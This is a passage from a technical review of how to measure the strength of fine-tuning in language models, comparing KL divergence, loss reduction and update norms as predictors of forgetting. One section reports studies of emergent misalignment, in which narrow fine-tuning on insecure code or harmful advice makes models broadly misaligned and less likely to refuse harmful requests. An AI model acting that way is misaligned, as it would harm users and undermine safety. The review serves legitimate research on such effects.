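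GRPO's usual penalty measures KL on the new task, where the theorem gives no guarantee against forgetting unless the new task resembles the old one. In experiments on vision-language models, this penalty made the new tasks harder to learn without consistently improving final accuracy across tasks. A researcher who uses KL to predict forgetting may therefore need prompts from the old tasks, which are often unavailable.

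### More data can mean less KL

Longer training can produce a lower KL. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on different numbers of factual questions and measured its divergence from the base model on questions that the base model already answered well. KL fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose with more examples. This happened with all five kinds of training data, and the later rise was steepest for facts that the base model knew poorly. With a batch size of 8 and one epoch, 60 examples take about 8 training steps and 240 take 30, so the model trained on 240 examples had a lower KL despite almost four times as many steps.

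Ye and colleagues suggest that training on only 60 examples is unstable and disturbs the model's predictions, and that a few more examples stabilize the model. Gao and colleagues found that KL rose steadily during reinforcement learning. The two results are not directly comparable, because Ye and colleagues compared separate runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, instead of following one run over time.

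Their way of measuring KL could also have contributed. They looked only at the first token of each answer, took the fine-tuned model's ten most probable tokens, and rescaled both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over those ten. They did this because the base model often begins with a word like "the", and they wanted to compare the models' knowledge rather than their phrasing.

However, the rescaling can hide a large change. Suppose the base model's answers begin with "the" 90% of the time, "Paris" 9% and "London" 1%, and the fine-tuned model's answers begin with "Paris" 90% of the time and "London" 10%. If the comparison leaves out "the", "Paris" is nine times as likely as "London" in both models, so the measured KL is zero. Over the whole vocabulary, reverse KL is 2.3 nats. The ten tokens can also differ from one fine-tuned model to the next, so part of the fall between 60 and 240 examples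 might come from comparing different tokens. Measuring the same models over the full vocabulary, and over complete answers, would show whether the fall remains.

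## Loss reduction on the fine-tuning data

Loss reduction measures how far a model's outputs have moved towards the answers in the fine-tuning data, whereas KL divergence measures how far they have moved from the base model's outputs in any direction. It uses the dataset's own prompts, and most training software already records the loss. Loss reductions are hard to compare across model sizes because small and large models start at different losses and can reach different ones.

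### Four versions of the unit

Write $L_0$ for the base model's loss, $L_1$ for its loss after fine-tuning, and $L_{\min}$ for its floor, the lowest loss it could reach on this kind of data. Researchers use loss in four ways:

- the nats per token gained, $L_0 - L_1$
- the fraction of the achievable reduction, $(L_0 - L_1)/(L_0 - L_{\min})$
- a fixed target loss, which every model in the study trains until it reaches
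- the number of training tokens a model needs to reach a target.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small model and a large one on the same data:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before fine-tuning | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Loss after fine-tuning | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Floor | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Nats per token gained | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fraction of the achievable reduction | 50% | 100% |

Each model's loss fell by 0.3 nats per token, so the probability it gives the correct token rose by a factor of about 1.35 on average (geometric mean). But the small model has covered half of its range and the large model all of it. To match the two models at half of their ranges, the researcher would have to stop the large model at a loss of 1.05, after a reduction of 0.15 nats per token.

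No fixed loss target works for this pair. The large model starts at 1.2, which is the lowest loss the small model can reach, so it already meets any target that the small model can meet. A fixed target is useful only when the models' loss ranges overlap, and even then the model that starts closer to the target receives less training.

### Training loss and held-out loss

Training loss is measured on the examples the model trains on, and held-out loss on similar examples it has never seen. A model can lower its training loss by memorising answers, but this doesn't lower its held-out loss. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* with labels chosen by coin flip. A model that memorises the training set can reduce its training loss from 0.69 nats to zero, but its expected held-out loss cannot fall below 0.69 nats.

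Held-out loss is therefore the better measure of what a model has learned about the task, but it is less reliable as a measure of how much training changed the model. For example, memorising random labels changes the weights and could cause side effects without reducing held-out loss.

Held-out loss can also rise again during a long run. O'Neill and colleagues trained models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. In every combination of model, dataset and training method, held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, by 40–120% on the harder tasks. Suppose a model's held-out loss starts at 0.9 nats, falls to 0.4 after two epochs and rises to 0.6 after eight. The final loss reduction is 0.3 nats, the same as if training had stopped when the loss first fell to 0.6, but the model has received many times as much training.

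The number of epochs before overfitting varies widely between studies. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that its models could train on the same fine-tuning data up to 64 times before overfitting. Model size may also affect overfitting. In the study by O'Neill and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model overfitted more than the 8-billion-parameter ones, so held-out loss reduction after eight epochs would understate the smaller model's dose by more. Reporting both training and held-out loss at several checkpoints makes overfitting visible.

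### Which tokens the loss covers

Loss per token is an average, so it depends on which tokens the researcher includes. In the customer-support dataset that O'Neill and colleagues used, an average example has 5,513 prompt tokens and 167 answer tokens under the Qwen3 tokenizer. If the loss on the answers falls by 0.3 nats and the loss on the prompts stays the same, the average over both falls by less than 0.01 nats. Most supervised fine-tuning, including theirs, counts only the answer tokens.

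Loss per token, like KL per token, depends on the tokenizer. The support answers average 167 tokens for Qwen3 and 129 for Llama, so a gain of 0.1 nats per token is 16.7 nats per answer for Qwen3 and 12.9 for Llama. On the security dataset, the averages are 998 and 1,003 tokens, so the same gain per token gives almost equal gains per answer. The conversion factor between the two model families therefore differs between the datasets.

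Even among the answer tokens, some have much less to do with the task than others. Donoway and colleagues separate format, such as always beginning with "The answer is", from content, the answer itself. A model usually learns the format within a few examples and the content much more slowly. Suppose an answer has four format tokens, each with a loss of 1 nat, and one content token with a loss of 2 nats. If fine-tuning removes all the loss on the format and none on the content, the average loss falls by 0.8 nats per token, from 1.2 to 0.4, even though the model has not improved at the task.

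A model that already knows the format starts with an average loss of 0.4. If fine-tuning lowers its loss on the content token from 2 to 0.5, the average falls to 0.1, a reduction of 0.3. Measured by loss reduction, this model was fine-tuned less than half as strongly as the one that learned only the format. This could distort a comparison between model sizes if the larger base model follows the required format more often before training. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens when the aim is to measure capability.

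### Why losses do not compare across datasets

O'Neill and colleagues used four datasets that differed by a factor of 18 to 23 in answer tokens per example, which they call token load. Token load explained about 60% of the variation in final loss within each model family. The base model's starting loss explained 1–2%, and learning rate and batch size each explained at most 7%. They conclude that token load sets the achievable loss, with longer answers leading to higher loss per token.

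They also fitted a curve to the losses of six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with the same LoRA recipe:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $L_\infty$ is the loss that the curve approaches as models grow.

| Dataset | Answer tokens per example (Qwen3) | Fitted $L_\infty$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 167 | 0.069 | 0.05–0.08 |
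| Leasing | 219 | 0.311 | 0.12–0.37 |
| Security | 998 | 0.376 | 0.24–0.42 |
| Documents | 3,019 | 0.349 | 0.30–0.41 |

A loss of 0.2 would be poor on the support data, but even an infinitely large model should not get that low on the documents data. Comparing absolute losses across datasets is therefore a poor way to judge which model learned more.

O'Neill and colleagues subtract the base model's loss to compare datasets. This corrects for different starting points, but the improvement shrank as token load rose, and the choice of dataset explained 69–88% of its variation. A gain of 0.3 nats can therefore mean different things on different datasets. Token load may not be the cause, because with only four datasets, any other property that puts them in roughly the same order, such as how freely the answers can be worded, would fit about as well.

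On a given dataset, larger models reached lower losses in both the Qwen and Llama families. The fitted exponents for LoRA are between 0.31 and 0.40, so a model with ten times the parameters has 40–49% as much loss above $L_\infty$. If a small and a large model train to the same loss, the small one will usually be closer to the lowest loss it can reach.

Equal losses don't guarantee equal behaviour either. Among versions of one model fine-tuned on one dataset, those with lower held-out loss generally scored higher on the customers' own evaluations. This pattern did not hold between model families, and on some tasks the Llama base models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but scored lower. This is another reason to compare model sizes within a single family.

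### Estimating the floor

The fraction of the achievable reduction corrects for different starting points and different limits, but nobody can directly observe the lowest loss a model could reach. The simplest estimate is the lowest held-out loss from a sweep of training settings, which depends on how thorough the sweep was. In the two-model example, if better settings would have taken the large model to a loss of 0.8, it has covered 75% of its range instead of 100%. A researcher who tunes the small model carefully and the large one hastily will overstate the large model's dose.

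The floor also depends on the amount of data. O'Neill and colleagues found that increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss on the leasing data by about 20% at each of three model sizes, and on the security data by about 8%. The achievable loss therefore has to be defined for a specific dataset and number of examples.

A fitted curve such as the one above provides a different floor, $L_\infty$, which is the same for every model size. It therefore measures progress towards what an ideal model could do rather than what this model could do. If the two models in the example share a floor of 0.6, the small one has covered 25% of the distance to it and the large one 50%. The fit can also be very uncertain. Suppose a model's loss on the leasing data falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With the fitted $L_\infty$ of 0.311, the model has covered 68% of the distance, but the ends of the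 95% interval for $L_\infty$ give 51% and 75%.

Another option is to compare a run with a reference run of the same model. In the Baseten experiments, LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, and between 97% and 99% for every model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies the same idea to behaviour instead of loss. It trains a random fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a behaviour, then divides the model's score by the score it reaches when all its parameters are trained for equally long, because models differ in how fully they can learn a behaviour. A reference run gives each model its own scale without an estimate of the floor, but only if the reference runs went equally well at every size.

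### Adding up the loss along the way

Donoway and colleagues avoid the floor by using the loss throughout training. Their measure, excess description length, takes the loss on each new training example just before the model trains on it, subtracts the final model's held-out loss, and adds up the differences over the first epoch:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right]$$

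On a graph of loss against examples seen, this is the area between the curve and the final held-out loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar area above the final loss as a rough estimate of how much information a model absorbs from its data. With random labels, the expected value of our measure is zero however long the model trains, because nothing it memorises helps on new examples.

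The area depends on how fast the loss falls as well as how far. Suppose one model has losses of 1.8, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 on four successive batches, and another has 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5. Both losses fall by 0.3 nats, but the areas are 0.3 and 0.6, so the slower learner scores twice as high. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much information the model had to take from the data, since the faster learner needed less. But if the area is used to measure dose, a small model could look more heavily trained just because it learns slowly.

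Donoway and colleagues also note that the same model and data can give different values under different learning rates, and they advise holding the training algorithm fixed or treating it as part of the experiment. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because small and large models often need different learning rates to train well.

### Forgetting as a function of loss

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) supports the idea that loss could serve as a general measure of fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 7B Chat on each of two datasets, using LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. One dataset was OpenOrca, which contains instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other was 100 news articles published after the model's pretraining. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as the cross-entropy between each fine-tuned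 model's predictions and the base model's on Wikipedia text, which is closely related to forward KL.

Forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the fine-tuning loss $L$ fell:

$$\text{forgetting} = s - cL$$

| Dataset | $c$ | $s$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 1.73 | 2.05 | 0.945 |
| News | 1.06 | 3.13 | 0.974 |

Each further 0.1-nat drop in fine-tuning loss thus came with about 0.17 nats of forgetting on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news articles. The rank had little effect on forgetting beyond its effect on the loss. Kalajdzievski concluded that developers could not avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer parameters, because either would also reduce how much the model learned.

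The slopes differed between the datasets, so equal loss reduction did not mean equal forgetting, even within one model. The kind of forgetting also differed, with the news articles doing more damage to accuracy on science questions and OpenOrca more to safety. The base model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 24 after training on news and 16 after OpenOrca. The line tended to predict too little forgetting when Kalajdzievski applied it to very different numbers of trained parameters and to other fine-tuning methods.

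Kalajdzievski also suggested that larger models forget more mainly because they reach a lower fine-tuning loss. If so, loss reduction would be an excellent unit for comparing models of different sizes, but Kalajdzievski used only one base model and could not test the suggestion.

Later experiments show that forgetting can vary a lot at the same fine-tuning loss. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million parameters to a loss of 3.2 nats on English text, then fine-tuned them all to the same loss on Spanish. Models fine-tuned at lower learning rates forgot less English. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps to the target without further reducing forgetting. Forgetting also fell sharply when they penalised KL divergence from the base model on text the base model had generated. Kalajdzievski's line therefore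 describes one training recipe, and other recipes can reach the same loss with much less forgetting.

Marek and colleagues also pretrained models of different sizes to the same English loss, then fine-tuned them to the same Spanish loss. The larger models forgot less. They attribute this to spare capacity, since a small model needs more pretraining text to reach a given loss and so has less room left for new information. This design equalises the starting loss and the fine-tuning dose measured in loss, but not the number of pretraining tokens per parameter.

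Some of their small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target within 100 epochs when the KL penalty was strong. A study that drops such runs will compare the large models with only the small-model runs for which the target was easy to reach. Reports of fine-tuning strength should therefore include the number of failed runs at each model size.

A researcher can reduce the influence of the learning rate by trying many settings and keeping the best. Watts and colleagues set a threshold for fine-tuning loss and took the lowest pretraining loss among the runs that met it. This shows how little a model has to forget to learn a given amount, rather than how much it forgot under one recipe. As the base models improved, this lowest loss often began to rise, much as in catastrophic overtraining.

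### Training loss and emergent misalignment

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether loss on the fine-tuning data also tracks emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its coding version and Phi-4 with LoRA on several narrow datasets, including insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and car maintenance advice. They also made two datasets from chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and one with the most downvoted. Both caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

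Language models then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to unrelated questions on scales from 0 to 100. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as loss on the training data fell. Under a logarithmic relation, reducing the loss from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the second reduction is half as large in nats.

This affects which version of the unit to use. In the two-model example, both losses fell by 0.3 nats, which was 17% of the small model's loss and 25% of the large model's. If the same logarithmic relation held for both, the large model would become about 1.6 times as misaligned as the small one, relative to where each started. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the same relation holds across model sizes.

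In some runs, such as Phi-4 on risky financial advice, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. After it levels off, loss can't serve as a dose, because checkpoints with different amounts of training have nearly the same loss.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to learn the narrow task with less misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, including cosine decay with and without restarts and several in which the rate repeatedly rose and fell. They then searched for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest such gap. The table shows the results for alignment scores on a set of harmfulness questions:

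| Number of questions | Largest gap in alignment score | Correlation between loss and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.4 points | 0.44 |
| 50 | 9.1 points | 0.35 |
| 100 | 4.1 points | 0.68 |
| 320 | 1.5 points | 0.84 |

No schedule produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. In a test with 24 questions, some schedules seemed to avoid much of the misalignment, but the largest gap was 1.5 points with 320 questions, so the earlier gaps were probably noise.

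This is good evidence that loss tracks misalignment within one model and dataset. On a set of 200 general questions, though, the correlation was only 0.51. The schedules also produced similar loss curves by the end of training, so the experiment covered a fairly narrow range of training paths. The result doesn't conflict with the finding of Marek and colleagues, who varied the learning rate much more directly and measured forgetting instead of misalignment.

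### Changes after the loss flattens

A model can keep changing after its loss has stopped falling. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs, once with a decaying learning rate and once with a constant one. The held-out losses were almost the same, at 0.14 and 0.13. The untuned model scored about 78% on IFEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions. The model trained with the decaying rate scored 39%, and the one trained with the constant rate scored 15%. This is only one pair of runs, but a 24-point difference is large.

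*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It derives an upper limit on how much one step of stochastic gradient descent can raise the loss on old tasks. The limit is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. If the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and stays there, the limit drops by only 13%, so each later step can cause almost as much forgetting as an early one unless the learning rate also falls.

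Side effects can also appear late in fine-tuning. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, an average of 93% of task learning came before emergent misalignment appeared. In the rest of such a run, behaviour changes a lot while the loss changes little, so small errors in matching the loss could produce large differences in the side effect.

### Tokens needed to reach a target

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a given loss. Glarou and Jaggi wanted to make dangerous knowledge hard to restore in models with public weights, and they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They pretrained models of four sizes on web text after removing the documents with the most medical content. For some models, they also took regular training steps that raised the loss on a sample of the removed documents, a method they call suppression.

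They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed. The target was the held-out PubMed loss of a model of the same size pretrained on unfiltered text, so larger models had to reach a lower loss. They divided the number of tokens each model needed to reach its target by the number that a filtered model of the same size needed.

| Parameters | Tokens needed, filtering only | Tokens needed, filtering and suppression | Ratio |
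|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Dividing by the result for a reference model of the same size removes any general difference in how fast small and large models learn medicine. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake faster learning in large models for weaker protection. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate and warmup that reached the target fastest, so a badly chosen rate should not make a model look resistant.

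The ratios are imprecise because the filtered models reached the target in only about three training steps of 40,960 tokens each. One step more or less for these models would change the ratio by roughly a quarter to a half. The largest models also had a weaker suppression setting than the others. But the number of tokens the suppressed models needed, which does not depend on the filtered models, rose more than fivefold from the smallest size to the largest.

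Models with the same PubMed loss were not equally good at medicine. When the 521-million-parameter models first reached the target, the suppressed model's loss on medical exam questions and other medical tasks was 2.32 nats per token higher than the unfiltered model's, and the filtered-only model's was 1.54 higher. Fine-tuning had also raised loss on general knowledge questions by 0.43 nats for the suppressed model and 0.09 for the filtered-only model. The suppressed model needed 13 times as many tokens to reach the same PubMed loss, which may explain the greater damage.

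The number of tokens a model needs to reach a target loss is often better used as the result of an experiment than as the dose. If Glarou and Jaggi had matched their models at equal PubMed loss and compared only what came afterwards, they would have removed the difference in learning speed that they set out to measure. Similarly, a study of whether large models pick up harmful behaviour faster than small ones should fix the number of tokens or report how many each model needed. Matching the loss on the harmful examples would give the large model less training because it learns faster.

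## Tests of which measure predicts side effects

Which of two models received more fine-tuning can depend on which of the four units is used. One way to choose a unit is to fine-tune many models, record several measures for each, and see which measure best predicts the side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind in *RL's Razor*, which tries to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

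Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained some models on worked answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others using GRPO, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, such as MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval for coding. Because a single learning rate could favour either method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. The GRPO models learned the new tasks with almost no loss of old skills, while the supervised models lost old skills as they improved on the new tasks, most sharply when trained on math.

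To find out what separated the two groups, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs trained to convergence. This would have taken too much compute with language models, so they reproduced the effect in a small image classifier.

### The ParityMNIST experiment

The classifier is a three-layer network with ten outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on two tasks together, using 500 images for each. In FashionMNIST, the network identifies the type of clothing in a picture. In ParityMNIST, it labels a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. An extra input indicated which task an image belonged to. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured forgetting on the clothing task.

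Because several labels are correct for each digit, models can have the same accuracy but very different KL divergences. Suppose the base model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 20% when it sees an even digit. A model that learns to answer 0 every time has a reverse KL of 1.61 nats, one that splits its answers equally between 0 and 4 has 0.92, and one that keeps the base model's probabilities has zero, although all three are always correct.

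The supervised runs used the first two of these labelling schemes, with 1 and 5 for the odd digits. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded any label of the correct parity. With 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two epochs, and counting checkpoints from the middle of runs, each method produced about 500 results. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each candidate measure, with these results:

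| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Distance between output probabilities (L2) | 0.56 |
| Activation change (L2) | 0.55 |
| Activation change (L1) | 0.52 |
| Weight change (L1, the sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

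$R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. At an $R^2$ of 0.96, the curve's typical error is about 20% of the overall spread in forgetting, compared with 65% at 0.58 and 81% at 0.34.

All the training methods fell on a single curve when plotted against forward KL, even the two supervised labelling schemes, which had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. All these measures tend to grow during training, so that shared trend can't explain why KL did so much better than weight change.

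Forward KL may have predicted side effects better than total variation because it keeps rising as a label's probability approaches zero. A fall from 20% to 1% adds 0.60 nats to forward KL, and a fall from 20% to 0.01% adds 1.52. Total variation is nearly the same in both cases.

The Fisher-weighted result is more surprising, because weighting squared weight changes by curvature approximates KL for small updates, and Shenfeld and colleagues computed the curvature on inputs from the old task, where forgetting happens. The highest learning rates in the sweep may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

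Of the four units, the table includes only KL and the spectral norm, not the Frobenius norm or loss reduction. Dividing by the size of the base weights would make no difference here, because every run started from the same model. It matters only when the base models differ, as in a comparison of model sizes.

### Sparse updates and bfloat16

Shenfeld and colleagues also considered counting how many weights had changed. Mukherjee and colleagues had argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. If so, changing fewer weights might have explained why models forget less after reinforcement learning.

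The sparsity came from bfloat16 rounding, which erased many of the small updates that reinforcement learning makes. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse. Every method also produced full-rank updates. The paper's table therefore gives no $R^2$ for sparsity or rank.

### Choosing the labels with the lowest KL

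Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether lowering KL would reduce forgetting, since a correlation alone doesn't show this. They used an "oracle" set of labels, chosen to be fully accurate while staying as close as possible to the base model.

Suppose the base model sees an even digit and gives the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 probabilities of 30%, 10%, 25%, 5% and 10%, with the other 20% on odd labels. The oracle removes the odd labels and divides the rest by 0.8, which gives 37.5%, 12.5%, 31.25%, 6.25% and 12.5%. Its reverse KL from the base model is 0.22 nats, compared with 1.20 for always answering 0. (The paper defines the oracle with forward KL, but that is infinite for any perfectly accurate model if the base model ever gives a wrong label some probability. The rescaled labels do minimise reverse KL.)

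Supervised training on oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy. In another test, a supervised model trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model showed the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting as that model. Forgetting therefore depended on the answers the model learned rather than the training algorithm.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't separate the effect of KL from that of weight or activation change. The oracle labels closely resemble the ones the network saw in pretraining, when the correct-parity label was random, so training on them probably moves the weights and activations less too. A sharper test would lower KL while holding weight change fixed.

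### A weaker fit in language models

In the language-model runs, the $R^2$ for KL fell from 0.96 to 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. KL can be computed exactly over ten labels, but it has to be estimated for long replies. They also point out that the fit's errors average zero, but this is true of any quadratic fitted by ordinary least squares, so it isn't evidence that the errors are noise.

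The paper gives $R^2$ values for the other measures only in ParityMNIST, but it also compares internal representations in language models. It uses a score that is 1 when two models represent the same Wikipedia paragraphs as similar. At similar accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the base model, and supervised models scored 0.56. A representation measure can therefore distinguish the two training methods, even though activation distances predicted forgetting poorly in the ParityMNIST classifier.

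*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise recommends an activation similarity score over weight change for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Among runs with nearly the best accuracy on a set of texture images, the one selected by weight change retained 23.0% of the model's performance on other data, while the best available run retained 86.2%. The similarity score ignores rotations and overall rescaling of the activations, which L1 and L2 distances count as change. This could be why activation change looks like a better predictor in one study than in the other.

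### A correlation of 0.52

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and they too attribute this to training on answers the model currently generates, but they found KL a less reliable predictor of forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average loss of accuracy across the other tasks, a math test and two safety tests.

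One supervised method used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the other used correct answers that the model had generated before training. The table gives forward KL and the loss of accuracy in percentage points for the two smallest models:

| New task and training | Llama-3.2-1B: KL | Llama-3.2-1B: loss | Qwen2.5-1.5B: KL | Qwen2.5-1.5B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
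| IFEval, 70B answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| IFEval, GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU, 70B answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU, GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown, own answers | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown, 70B answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown, GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Across these 18 results, the Pearson correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. A straight line therefore explains only 27% of the variation, an $R^2$ of 0.27, compared with the $R^2$ values of 0.96 and 0.71. A curve would not fit much better, since the rank correlation is only 0.54.

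Pooling the tasks accounts for much of the gap. The KL values for Countdown are far larger than the rest, probably because they are totals over whole replies and the Countdown prompt asks the model to think before answering. A given KL can therefore come with very different amounts of forgetting, depending on the task. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere, while after supervised training on IFEval it had a KL of 61.1 and lost 26.2 points. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for the other two. Their squares, 0.56 and 0.81, fall on either side of the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although each correlation comes from only six results.

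The studies also cover different amounts of variation. Shenfeld and colleagues swept learning rates and training lengths, so their models fall all along the range from slight to severe forgetting. Chen and colleagues' results fall mostly into two clusters, with GRPO low on both measures and supervised training high on both. KL easily separates the clusters, which accounts for most of the correlation within tasks.

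KL is much worse at predicting which of the two supervised methods causes more forgetting. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the larger KL forgot less. Some of these reversals are small enough to be noise, and Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples. But on Countdown, Qwen lost ten more points when trained on the 70B model's answers than when trained on its own, even though its KL was slightly lower. Two supervised datasets produced the same curve of forgetting against KL in ParityMNIST, but KL may not reliably rank supervised datasets by the forgetting they cause in language models.

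### KL on new prompts and forgetting on old ones

Both studies measured KL on prompts from the new task, but Luo and colleagues' bound on forgetting requires measuring it on prompts from the old task. *TMS* (2026) proves a similar bound for reverse KL, which also must be measured on the prompts used for scoring. KL on the new task can predict forgetting only if changes there affect old tasks consistently.

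That link does not hold for some kinds of training. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with an n-gram memory, which ties what it learns to short sequences of tokens. In one experiment, the memory changed the model's representations of general text by 6.1%, compared with 30.3% for a version of LoRA that merges each task's update into the model. Yet loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.69 with the memory and by 0.46 with merged LoRA. Drift measured on the earlier tasks' inputs did track this rise in loss. The study measured representation drift rather than KL, but a change confined to particular inputs could make either measure misleading.

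Penalising KL during training also has mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned four models on new documents with and without a penalty for moving away from the base model's outputs, at the same learning rate. On invented news articles, the penalty almost eliminated the loss of math ability in Qwen2.5-3B, whose score fell from 37.2 to 36.2 with the penalty and to 23.9 without it. On biomedical documents, the penalty made Llama-3.1-8B worse at math, coding and following instructions than ordinary fine-tuning did. A penalty doesn't measure the KL a run ends with, so these results don't show that low KL fails to protect a model.

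### Output change against update norm at five model sizes

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, plotted output change against update size for Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama models of 3 and 8 billion. They were studying which LoRA parameters matter most. Using GRPO on math problems, they trained both full LoRA and a version that froze $A$ and trained only a small subset of the entries of $B$, chosen either at random or by their importance as estimated from early gradients.

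The horizontal axis is the norm of the trained entries of $B$ multiplied by $\alpha/r$. When $A$ is frozen at its random starting values, the Frobenius norm of the update $\Delta W$ is about 1.4 times this value at any model width. The axis is therefore close to an absolute update norm, not divided by the size of the base weights. The vertical axis is the change in the model's 25 most probable next tokens, or KL in a second set of plots. Both are averaged over the text of 100 math problems, not the models' answers.

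At similar update norms, random subsets barely changed the outputs, while chosen subsets changed them substantially. The final values of forward KL were:

| Model | Chosen entries | Random entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.283 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.240 | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.074 | 0.001 |

(The entries in the middle column are those with the largest average squared gradients.)

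In Sehanobish and Lovering's experiments, the choice of entries changes KL by a factor of about 20 to 70 at a similar update norm, so no single curve of KL against norm could fit even one of the models. They do not report that the curves coincide across model sizes. Curves for one way of choosing entries might still coincide, but the settings would complicate that comparison, because the Llama runs used a lower learning rate for the larger model, and the paper's text and settings table give different LoRA ranks for the smallest Qwen model.

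The final KL also follows no consistent trend with model size, falling as the Qwen models get larger but rising from the smaller Llama to the larger one. Sehanobish and Lovering did not measure forgetting, so their results are evidence about how weight change relates to output change, but not about which of the two predicts side effects.

### Update norms after distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used random lookup tables as invented facts. They taught these facts to teachers by supervised fine-tuning, then distilled the teachers into students. They report the Frobenius norm of each student's update, pooled over all the matrices that LoRA adapted.

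Each student in this table trained on text it had generated itself, with one of two objectives. KL here measures how far the student is from its teacher, not from the base model.

| Objective | Qwen3-4B: update norm | Qwen3-4B: facts recalled | Gemma-2-2B: update norm | Gemma-2-2B: facts recalled |
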